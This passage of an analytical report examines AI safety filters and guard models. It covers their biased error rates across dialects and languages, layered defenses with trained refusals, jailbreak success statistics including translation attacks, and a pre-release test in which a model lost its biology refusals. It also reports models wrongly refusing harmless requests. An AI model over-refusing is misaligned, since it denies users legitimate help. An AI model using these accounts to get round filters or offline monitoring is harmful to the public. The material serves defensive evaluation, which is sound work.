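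Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the study could measure how often the classifiers flagged each group's tweets, but not how often they were wrong. Differences in what people wrote could explain part of the gap. But when Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same rude word, the gap usually shrank but didn't disappear.

Having few training examples in a language causes a different kind of mistake. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier for chatbot requests that covers 46 languages. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful examples and left the harmless ones in English. The classifier learned to treat text in non-Latin scripts as dangerous, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

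### One threshold for two dialects

A small difference in average scores can produce a large difference in how often a classifier wrongly blocks harmless texts. Suppose that harmless texts score 0.20 on average in dialect A and 0.25 in dialect B, and that the scores in each dialect follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.10.

A threshold of 0.5 is 3 standard deviations above the average for dialect A but only 2.5 above the average for dialect B. At 0.4, the distances are 2 and 1.5.

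| Threshold | Harmless texts blocked, dialect A | Harmless texts blocked, dialect B | Ratio | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 0.62% | 4.6 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 0.4 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 | 4.4 percentage points |

The stricter threshold, 0.4, lowers the ratio from 4.6 to 2.9 but widens the gap. Among 100,000 harmless texts in each dialect, extra blocks for speakers of dialect B rise from about 490 to 4,400. A company that reported only the ratio could still truthfully announce that its stricter filter had cut the disparity.

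The gap seems the better measure of what users lose, because it counts blocked requests. The ratio is more useful for spotting a problem when blocks are rare. If a developer publishes both rates, readers can calculate the gap or the ratio themselves.

If a filter's scores differ by dialect, a larger safety margin would widen the gap in error rates between dialects, and a looser threshold wouldn't remove it. *How AI Fails* (2025) describes a teaching tool that lets people adjust the sensitivity of an open toxicity model. At every setting, the model blocked one group more than the other when both said the same thing in different dialects.

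### Audits of commercial moderation services

The early studies used simple classifiers, so companies might have fixed these problems since. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They used four collections of text in which half the examples were hateful.

The errors differ considerably between Civil Comments, which contains mostly explicit abuse, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which concentrates on implicit hate. Implicit hate belittles a group without slurs or open insults.

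| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55% |

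Every service missed more implicit hate than explicit hate. Google missed the least in both collections, but only by flagging at least half of the harmless text. These rates don't predict how often the services flag everyday messages, because the harmless examples came from collections built to study hate speech.

Error rates were far higher than the averages for texts about some groups. In a third collection, 400 texts were about Jewish people, and only 200 of them were toxic. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

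Hartmann and colleagues also changed only the identity term in a sentence, so any change in the score had to come from that term. They used about 9,000 pairs of real sentences and 26,000 pairs of artificial ones made from templates that Dixon's team had written. Replacing a term for the majority group with "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, that would be enough to block a sentence that otherwise scored 0.3.

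Other groups were affected less, and some not at all. Terms for Latino people often scored slightly lower than the word "white" in the same sentence. A filter can therefore be unfair to one minority and lenient towards another, and an average across minorities hides these differences.

All five services missed implicit hate against LGBT people and also flagged too much harmless text about them. Their reliance on identity terms helps explain how one group can suffer both errors. A service that relies on words like "gay" can flag a man for mentioning his sexuality and miss an indirect insult that uses no such word.

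The researchers read 928 wrongly flagged texts. Depending on the service, neutral sentences with an identity term made up 6–27% of the wrong flags, counter-speech (which argues against hate and often quotes it) made up 6–9%, and dialect made up 1–7%. Because these are shares of the mistakes in collections that may contain little dialect, they don't show that dialect speakers have a low risk of being wrongly flagged.

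Words about the body can also cause wrong flags. "Penis" was among the five words that contributed most to Amazon's wrong flags in one collection, and "breast" was among the top five for Microsoft in another. A question about a breast lump or a sexually transmitted infection might therefore score higher than it should. However, Hartmann and colleagues tested hate speech, not health questions, so their results don't show how often filters wrongly block questions about sexual health.

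In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested Perspective and services from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai. All four showed their largest gaps on sexual orientation, which is consistent with the audit by Hartmann and colleagues. But Hartmann and colleagues found OpenAI's service the least biased, while Achara and Chhabra rated it the least fair and Google's the fairest.

The two teams measured different things. Achara and Chhabra mainly compared how often each service flagged comments about different groups, whether or not the comments were abusive. A filter that flags at random is almost perfectly fair by this measure, and they used one as their standard of fairness. Google's service may have scored well partly because it flagged so many comments about every group. The word-swapping test is better evidence of bias because it compares sentences that differ only in the group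 they mention.

### Guard models in eleven languages

Guard models are openly available classifiers, usually built from language models, that developers can add to a chatbot. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested three of them along with a keyword list and an older toxicity classifier.

The test used sentences that express hate implicitly and harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as those in which a speaker quotes an insult to condemn it. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked the sentences. The table gives results for two guard models, Qwen3Guard (the 8-billion-parameter version) and PolyGuard, in four of the eleven languages.

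| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models wrongly flagged Hindi text least often because they recognized so little of it that they let most of it through, including much of the hate. The keyword list flagged none of the harmless Hindi text and missed all of the hate, because its Hindi entries were in the Devanagari script.

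Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each model ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. In nine languages, the average rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, so the gap between languages was wider for the larger model. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because a filter that ranks sentences almost at random will make many mistakes at any threshold.

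The researchers argue that Arabic speakers face both kinds of error under PolyGuard, since it flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language and missed more hate than in any language except Hindi. The evidence is good for the misses but weak for the wrong flags. PolyGuard's highest and lowest rates of wrong flags differed by 12.3 percentage points, and the researchers calculated that chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6.

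Chance alone can produce large gaps in comparisons like this, because some language always comes last. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a filter has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and testers try 100 cases per language, the best and worst results will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average.

All three researchers are connected to Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations, so they have an interest in showing the weaknesses of word-based filters. The guard models were designed to judge requests to a chatbot, not for the task they were given here, which may partly explain the high rates of wrong flags.

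HaloGuard's developers tested their classifier on the task it was built for. Its policy covers weapons and malware as well as hate, which makes it more like the filters used with the strongest models. After the problem with the Chinese weather sentence, they also translated harmless examples, but large differences remained.

| Language group | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
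|---|---:|---:|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |

These figures are for the smaller of two versions. The larger one still flagged 60.7% of the harmless Indic requests and 52.6% of the Southeast Asian ones. Speakers of these languages were wrongly blocked more often than English speakers and were also less protected.

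The classifier did about as well on most of the other language groups as on English. *HaloGuard 1.0* makes their results look worse by comparing them with a 4.3% false positive rate from separate English tests. The overall average matches the group results only if the Indic and Southeast Asian groups contained one language each, probably Hindi and Thai, so Tamil or Vietnamese speakers may face different rates.

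Harmful examples made up 28.7% of HaloGuard's Indic training data and 30.1% of its Southeast Asian data, but only 26.7% of the data for the European group, which had the fewest wrong flags. These figures contradict the developers' view that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups did badly because they had the smallest shares of harmful examples. The quality of the examples may matter more than their number. The results also aren't broken down by subject, so they can't show whether a question about malware is more likely to trigger the filter in Hindi than in English.

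### Local speech and mixed languages

Singaporeans often write in Singlish, an English-based creole that borrows from Malay, Tamil and Hokkien, a Chinese language. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a test of 1,341 Singlish texts and translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Most of the 13 filters they tried treated "jump down MRT track" as a serious sign of self-harm. The MRT is the city's metro, and Singaporeans commonly use the phrase when they are merely frustrated.

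Chua and colleagues scored classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and found that scores varied widely by language. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.5% in Singlish but only 0.6% in Tamil, so it must have missed nearly all the harmful Tamil texts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 81.7% in Singlish and 76.7% in Tamil.

Good scores on this test don't rule out overblocking. Because 76.6% of the texts were unsafe, a filter that flagged everything would have scored an F1 of about 87%, higher than the best real filter's average (82.3%). The comparison between companies isn't quite fair. Chua and colleagues looked for difficult examples by searching for texts that fooled certain filters, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, and then scored the same companies' filters on them.

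People who speak several languages often switch between them within a sentence. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, tested how a filter tuned on English handles text that mixes Tamil and English. They trained a classifier to recognise hate in English posts and set two score thresholds. The filter allowed posts below the lower threshold, flagged those above the upper one, and sent the rest to human review.

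They then ran the filter on 3,017 English posts and on mixed Tamil and English versions of them. The decision changed for 26.5% of the posts. Wrong flags on harmless posts rose from 6.9% to 10.4%, and the share of posts sent to review rose from 13.8% to 29.7%. The share of hateful posts that went straight through fell from 4.0% to 1.1%. This filter was mostly stricter with unfamiliar language, whereas the guard models in the previous test mostly let romanised Hindi through. The type of error that affects a group more seems to depend on the filter as well as the language.

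A model generated the mixed posts, and real Tamil speakers may mix the languages differently. The researchers checked 500 of the posts by hand and removed about a quarter of the original set for problems such as changed meaning.

Evidence about non-native English is less direct, because it comes from a study of answer quality rather than blocking. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open models on 190,911 variants of real writing requests that differed in fluency. The least fluent requests got noticeably worse answers. Spelling mistakes didn't carry over into the answers, but weaknesses in vocabulary and organisation did. A learner of English could therefore get worse answers even if the safety filter treated everyone equally.

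Newer work on African American English also comes partly from related tasks, such as emotion detection. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that the best models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in texts with many features of the dialect. Two of the models also missed joy in such texts 3.5 to 4 times as often. A filter that uses anger as a sign of abuse could make the same mistake, but the experiments didn't include a safety filter.

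### Refusals by the whole system

The main model can also refuse a user, and many tests can't separate its refusals from a filter's. The results below therefore describe whole systems.

Language rarely seems to cause wrong refusals of medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) covers such questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2.0% of the questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, but none in English, German or Spanish. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. *AfriGuard* (2026) likewise reports that models seldom refused safe requests in ten African languages.

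Missed harmful requests are the more common problem in languages with little training data. In 2023, researchers translated dangerous English requests into such languages and raised their success rate against GPT-4 from under 1% to 79%. The models in the AfriGuard tests also generally refused unsafe requests more often in English translation. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that protection against jailbreaks is generally weaker outside English, though two models tested in Swahili differed by up to 31 percentage points.

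Some models, though, are easier to attack in English than in languages with little training data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyses 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages, and finds this pattern in 22 of the configurations. A company that assumes its models are always weakest in languages with little training data could overlook attacks in English.

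What users say about themselves can also affect how often a model refuses them. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), simulated users told ChatGPT which American football team they supported before making a request. ChatGPT refused Los Angeles Chargers fans the most in every category. It refused them 5% more than Philadelphia Eagles fans on requests for censored information, 7% more on right-leaning political requests and 10% more on left-leaning ones.

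One of the league's 32 teams had to come last, so the size of the gap may be partly luck. Luck is less likely to explain why the same team came last in every category. The system also seemed to infer users' politics from their team. It treated Dallas Cowboys fans, who are among the most conservative in the league, much like users who said they were conservative.

Models may also respond differently to a dialect than to a stated identity. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier research in which models described African Americans favourably when the text mentioned race, but judged speakers negatively when only the dialect suggested their race. A test that only adds "I am Black" to a request could therefore miss bias against people who write in African American English.

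This research doesn't show that a separate safety classifier uses such clues. A classifier could in principle, since some filters process a user's saved memory along with the request, and that memory may include the user's religion, politics or sexuality.

### Comparing the remedies

Developers can try to fix the labels, the training data or the threshold.

Relabelling helps when annotators have misunderstood harmless speech. In Sap's experiment, a short note about dialect cut the share of offensive ratings for African American English (AAE) tweets by about a fifth. Choosing annotators carefully may matter as much. Sabadin and colleagues cite a later study in which people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on their labels would flag more harmless AAE and miss more anti-Black language, and changing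 the threshold wouldn't correct both errors.

Balanced data helps when a filter has learned to treat a word or script as dangerous in itself. For every harmful example in Hindi, the developer adds a harmless one in Hindi on the same topic, so the language no longer predicts the label. HaloGuard's results suggest that this removes only part of the problem. Adding harmless examples can also cause new errors. When HaloGuard's developers first added many languages without controlling the mix, harmless translations grew to about two-thirds of the data, and the classifier began to miss more harmful requests in English.

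For the rarest languages, there may be too little text to balance. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier trained on 13 widely used languages, chosen to represent clusters of similar ones, and meant to cover 100. This takes much less work than collecting examples in each language, but the filter can't learn a local idiom this way, such as the Singaporean one about the metro.

A developer can also set a separate threshold for each group. In the invented example, raising the threshold for dialect B from 0.5 to 0.55 would cut its rate of wrong blocks from 0.62% to 0.14%, the same as dialect A's. The effect on misses depends on how harmful texts score. If they also score 0.05 higher in dialect B than in dialect A, the new threshold catches the same share of them as the old one does in dialect A.

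But suppose harmful texts average 0.60 in both dialects, again with a standard deviation of 0.10. The filter misses 16% of them at a threshold of 0.5 and 31% at 0.55. At the higher threshold, speakers of dialect B would have fewer harmless texts blocked but less protection from abuse, which often comes from people in the same community.

Separate thresholds are more practical for languages than for dialects. Software can usually tell Portuguese from French, and the toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested needed a different threshold for each, because its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.83 in Portuguese and 0.03 in French. Detecting a dialect means guessing a person's background from their words, which many users would object to. An attacker could also imitate a dialect with a looser threshold.

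Human review can help with text that the filter often misclassifies. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tried sending a post to review whenever the filter classified its English and mixed-language versions differently. This reduced automatic errors but gave reviewers more work. A social network can hold a doubtful post for an hour, but a chatbot user expects an answer in seconds, so a developer would probably have to use a second, stronger classifier instead of a person.

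### Why equal error rates and equal precision conflict

Even with perfect labels, a developer has to decide what equal treatment means. It could aim for the same false positive rate and recall in every group, so that a harmless request is equally likely to get through no matter who writes it. Or it could aim for the same precision, so that a flag is equally strong evidence of harm in every group.

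A filter usually can't have both the same error rates for two groups and the same share of correct blocks if one group sends harmful requests more often. Suppose each group sends 10,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful in group A and 0.1% in group B. The filter catches 90% of the harmful requests in both groups and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. About 48% of the requests it blocks from group A are harmful, compared with about 8% from group B.

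| Group | Harmful requests | Caught | Harmless requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| B | 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The error rates are equal, but 48% of flags are correct in group A and only one in twelve in group B. To raise group B's precision to 48% with the same recall, the developer would have to cut the number of wrong blocks in that group from about 100 to 10. A harmless request from group A would then be ten times as likely to be blocked as one from group B.

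The general rule follows from the definition of precision. If b is the share of a group's requests that are harmful, then

precision / (1 − precision) = [b / (1 − b)] × [recall / false positive rate].

Suppose a classifier has the same recall and false positive rate for two groups, but the share of requests that are harmful differs between them. Its precision, the share of blocked requests that are actually harmful, must then differ too, except in trivial cases such as a filter that never blocks a harmless request.

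Equal error rates seem the better aim for ordinary blocks, because a person with a harmless question shouldn't be less likely to get an answer because of what others in their group do. Precision matters more when a flag can lead to further action, such as suspending an account. In the example, a reviewer who treated every flag as equally suspicious would be much too hard on group B.

b is hard to measure. If annotators mistake harmless messages in a dialect for harmful ones, its speakers will appear to send more harmful messages than they do, and a developer aiming for equal precision could then block more of their messages on the basis of that mistake.

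Comparing groups also takes a lot of data. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the error rate is 10% in most languages, testers need about 200 cases per language to have a good chance of spotting a language where it is 20%, and about 800 to spot one where it is 15%. The best filters for weapons topics flag around 0.05% of all traffic. At that rate, 800 harmless requests would produce less than one wrong block on average, so outside testers using a sample of this size couldn't tell whether Tamil speakers were blocked twice as often as English speakers.

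Developers have enough traffic to find out whether some users get far less from a model than others. For Fable 5, they could count interrupted sessions by language and calculate the share of each language's blocks that reviewers judged wrong.

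## Whether filters replace or support training the model to refuse

Filters and models trained to refuse both make mistakes, so developers have to decide how much to rely on each. If either worked perfectly, a developer wouldn't need the other.

### The case for each

One argument for relying mostly on filters for refusals is that a developer can update a filter quickly, without retraining the main model.

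Filters also let the main model stay broadly helpful. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-6 family, resisted far more jailbreaks than older models did. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some of that gain may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A developer that relies on filters can serve one helpful model to everyone and choose the filter for each customer.

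Recent designs weaken both arguments. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky, so learned refusals can now differ between users too. A filter that reads the main model's activations also isn't fully separate from that model, because activation patterns differ between models and OpenAI has to train and tune the filter for each one.

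The argument for using both is that each layer can catch what the other misses. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, it wrote that "no single safeguard is sufficient" against determined misuse, and described the model's trained refusals as the first boundary. Sharma and colleagues recommended using other defences alongside their classifiers because some jailbreaks would get through. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, still treats model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring as distinct protections.

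OpenAI trains Astra to refuse content that its policy prohibits, and uses filters to block some further dual-use help, such as large-scale automated searches for software flaws. Vetted users can have some of those extra blocks lifted, but not the blocks on the most dangerous help. It makes sense to train the model to refuse help with weapons, because almost nobody should get it and the refusal can be permanent. Whether someone should get dual-use help depends on who they are, so it is better to restrict it with a filter that the developer can remove.

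### The arithmetic of two layers

A harmful request gets through only if both layers miss it:

share missed by both = share the model misses × share of those that the filter also misses.

Suppose the model and the filter each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, the filter also misses 10% of what the model misses, and the system misses 10% × 10% = 1%. If they miss exactly the same requests, the filter adds nothing and the system still misses 10%. If their errors partly overlap, so that the filter misses 30% of what gets past the model, the system misses 3%.

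Either the filter or the model can wrongly refuse a harmless request. If each refuses 1% of harmless requests, users lose 2% of them when the two never refuse the same request, and only 1% when they always do. Layers that make the same mistakes refuse fewer harmless requests in total, but they also stop fewer attacks.

Anthropic's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 10,000 jailbreak prompts shows how much a filter can add to a weak layer. Without classifiers, 86% of the attacks succeeded. With them, 4.4% did. Since

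4.4 / 86 ≈ 5.1%,

the classifiers stopped about 95% of what got past the model.

The test doesn't show how well the classifiers would have done alone. The model refused 14% of the attacks, and the classifiers might have missed some of those, so alone they would have let through between 4.4% and 18.4%. If the model's errors and the classifiers' errors were independent, the figure would be 5.1%, and the model's refusals would have lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point. That would support leaving refusals to the filter, at least for a model from 2024.

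Trained refusals have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on jailbreak prompts with the production safeguards off, so the test measured only the models' own refusals.

| Subject of the jailbreak prompts | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
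| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The comparison puts Sol at a disadvantage, because OpenAI instructed the attacking models to write prompts that would beat earlier GPT models, and Astra had trained against some of the same attackers. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training, so Astra probably learned more than how to recognise familiar attacks.

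Given these results, a filter adds less protection when the model already refuses most attacks. If each model received 1,000 of the high-risk biology attacks, Sol would let 942 through, and a filter that misses 5% would stop about 895 of them. Astra would let 27 through, and the same filter would stop about 26. The filter would wrongly block the same number of harmless requests in both cases. So as trained refusals get better, a filter that blocks many harmless requests becomes harder to justify, provided the developer can be sure that the refusals still work.

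Fortune (2026) reported that Astra "still complied with 8.5% of requests" in one cybersecurity evaluation. The same figures appear in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and in the system card, which explains that the jailbreak tests bypass the production safeguards. The result therefore describes the model without those safeguards, though readers could easily take it as a description of the whole product.

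Developers can try to make the layers fail on different requests. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. This should help, but attackers discard every prompt that either layer stops and reuse the ones that beat both. Multiplying the two layers' miss rates from ordinary tests will therefore probably underestimate how often a skilled attacker succeeds.

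### How a working filter can hide a weakened model

In autumn 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio tested several versions built from the same saved state of the model but with different safeguards. Some had the full production safeguards. Others had the biology classifiers turned off, which left only the model's learned refusals. A "railfree" version had neither classifiers nor learned refusals, so SecureBio could measure what the model was able to do.

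One of the tests asked the model, working as an agent, to carry out a hazardous biology task.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused on the task |
|---|---:|
| Full production safeguards | 100% |
| Biology classifiers off, early version | 2.1% |
| Biology classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Railfree | 0% |

The 2.1% was a surprise because earlier models had refused the task every time with their classifiers off. Those models included GPT-6 Astra and the launch candidate described in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

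The early version sometimes replaced the dangerous input in SecureBio's request with a harmless one and then kept helping. That lowers the direct risk, but SecureBio warns that the help could still carry over to dangerous inputs. The model also still had the ability to do harm. Its railfree version scored 69.8% on the task, only slightly less than the 72.8% that GPT-6 Astra's railfree version had scored.

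SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. OpenAI restored the refusals in about a week, which suggests that developers can sometimes repair trained behaviour quickly before a launch.

The perfect score after the repair is weaker evidence than the perfect scores before it. OpenAI knew which task had exposed the problem, and a model can learn to refuse one kind of request without becoming more likely to refuse similar ones. A test on a different hazardous task that OpenAI hadn't seen would be stronger evidence.

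SecureBio may have found part of a wider problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models for high-risk requests after noticing that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, credited OpenAI with reporting this plainly but thought it had solved only part of the problem. It isn't clear whether the lost refusals and the weaker resistance had the same cause.

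A test of the finished product couldn't have detected the lost refusals. If the model refuses a share m of dangerous requests and the filter independently blocks a share f, the whole system stops

1 − (1 − m)(1 − f).

If the filter blocks every harmful request, the combined share blocked or refused is 100%, however many the model would refuse on its own. If the filter blocks 95%, a fall in the model's own refusals from 100% to 2.1% would lower the combined share only from 100% to 95.1%. A tester who saw that drop might attribute it to a small change in the filter.

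Ordinary records wouldn't necessarily help either, because if an input classifier blocks a request before the model starts to write, nobody learns what the model would have answered. As the filter improves, its developer learns less about the model from live traffic.

The weakness would have mattered as soon as somebody got past the filter or OpenAI lifted it. SecureBio mentions both jailbreaks and trusted access as reasons to keep the model's own refusals strong. If a developer tested only the complete product and then turned off the biology classifiers for an approved laboratory, refusals on this task would fall from 100% to 2.1%, and the developer would not have known this from its tests. Even if all the laboratory's scientists were honest, someone who stole one of their passwords would get the same help.

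OpenAI's programmes are less risky than this example because they leave some blocks in place, but those blocks also come from a filter. A vetted virologist may have a good reason to ask about a dangerous virus but not for help with this task, so the model should refuse the task even when no filter blocks it.

Developers therefore need to test each layer separately. OpenAI says it does, and that it runs its main safety evaluations without system-level safeguards to ensure that the model's underlying behaviour meets its standards. But it was outside testers who reported that a version OpenAI gave them refused almost no requests on a task its predecessors had always refused. OpenAI might have found the missing refusals itself before the launch.

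A model can refuse one task every time and still be unreliable on others, because it may recognise a plainly dangerous request but be easy to fool with a disguised one. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the same task with its filters disabled, yet it stopped only 5.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks in OpenAI's later test. SecureBio's experts also found that, without filters, Sol occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers.

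### Safe completions

OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions with GPT-5 in 2025. The model learns to be as helpful as the safety policy allows, which can mean answering part of a question instead of either answering it fully or refusing.

If someone asked how thieves steal cars with keyless entry, a model with older training would either answer or decline, depending on whether it classed the question as acceptable. A model trained on safe completions can explain in general terms that thieves extend the range of the key's signal, and recommend a shielded pouch for the key, without describing how to build the equipment. This answer gives the car's owner what they need without helping a thief much, so the model doesn't have to determine which of them is asking.

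Giving a partial answer suits dual-use subjects, but it doesn't help a professional who needs the missing part. An engineer who tests car locks for a manufacturer would still have to get the details elsewhere or through a trusted access programme.

Filters can cancel the benefit of safe completions. An input classifier that blocks the question about car theft stops the model from writing a safe answer, so the owner gets no help. An output classifier could let that answer through. Safe completions therefore work best with filters that check what the model wrote, at least for requests where a partial answer is possible.

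OpenAI has published results for the model's own behaviour in biology, without the filters. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Biology prompts | What the score measures | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Severe | Safe answers | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual use | Safe answers | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign | Not refusing too much | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

If the scores are read as shares, unsafe answers to severe prompts fell from 5.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% with GPT-6 Astra. Wrong refusals of benign prompts doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI calls this a slight regression in return for much better safety.

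Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on how common dangerous questions are. If 1 in 1,000 of a million biology questions were severe, then at these rates Astra would give 55 fewer unsafe answers to the 1,000 severe questions and wrongly refuse about 11,000 more of the 999,000 harmless ones. That is about 200 extra wrong refusals for each unsafe answer avoided, which is worthwhile if the answer could help someone start an epidemic but not if it repeats a textbook. Users would probably see fewer wrong refusals in practice, since test prompts tend to be harder than everyday questions.

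The complete product, Astra with its safeguards, shows the same pattern. On SecureBio's BioTIER prompts, it refused 82.9% of those it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99% for Sol.

Outside biology, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI drew many of the tests from difficult real conversations that its older models had handled badly, so the results can show which model is better but not how often either fails in normal use.

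Better judgement in the model can reduce the need for a cautious filter, and xAI's Grok 4.6 is the clearest example. In the agent test of routine and hazardous biology tasks described earlier, filters caused most of the refusals across models, acting before the models began to reason about the task. But LatchBio attributes Grok 4.6's results mainly to the model's own intelligence, not to input classifiers, and found no loss of general performance in biology.

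This makes sense for agents. A filter that reads only the opening request has to judge it by its subject, but a model that has opened the files can tell that a routine-looking job contains something dangerous. It could also find that an alarming job is harmless. Grok 4.6 still completed about two-fifths of the hazardous tasks, so its judgement wasn't good enough to replace filters either.

### No filter catches everything

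In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use standard assumptions in cryptography to argue that no efficient filter outside a model, however well built, can be guaranteed to catch everything harmful. They conclude that developers can't make an AI system safe by leaving its judgement to a separate program.

The result is about what filters can guarantee and doesn't measure how often real filters fail. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in contrived ways, but they point out that some attacks on other computer systems began as theoretical curiosities. Their conclusion is a good reason not to promise that a filter is unbeatable, but it doesn't justify removing one that stops 95% of attacks.

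Developers mostly reply that a filter only has to be hard to beat, not impossible. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built with deep learning, and tries to make them slow and difficult to find. In biology, it expects an attacker to need repeated help as problems come up, so a single answer that gets past the filter is less worrying than a steady supply.

An invented example shows how blocking and account bans work together. Suppose an attacker needs 20 separate answers, each request has a 10% chance of getting through, and the developer closes an account after ten blocked requests. On average the attacker gets about 1.1 answers from each account:

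10 × 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1.

Collecting all 20 would take about 18 accounts. If a second, independent layer cut the chance to 1%, the number would rise to about 200. Opening that many accounts costs money, and the pattern might attract attention.

A low success rate protects much less when attackers can make unlimited attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against GPT-6.2 Astra at 2.9% for biological weapons and 1.4% for chemical ones. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success on biological weapons after 24 attempts.

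In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models. Only 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, but 1,179 participants (26%) broke a model at least once. Success rates varied widely between models. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra, or about once in 330 attempts, and 11.4% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, or about once in nine. These rates don't separate the effect of filters from that of trained refusals.

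Closing accounts works badly against someone who has a universal jailbreak, because that person might get all 20 answers without being blocked once. Developers therefore also use offline monitoring, checking conversations after the model has answered. No user is waiting, so the checks can be slower and can compare many conversations. This helps against attackers who split a dangerous job into harmless-looking pieces.

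OpenAI may give an account that looks risky a deeper automated review, and sometimes a human one. It can then move the account to stricter filters, invite the user to apply for trusted access, restrict certain capabilities or ban the account. A business that builds on OpenAI's models can label its traffic by user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the business's other users.

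Offline monitoring catches a harmful answer only after the user has received it, so its value depends on how long the rest of the attack takes. Making a biological weapon would probably take months, which leaves time to investigate, but someone with a working exploit could break into a company within hours.

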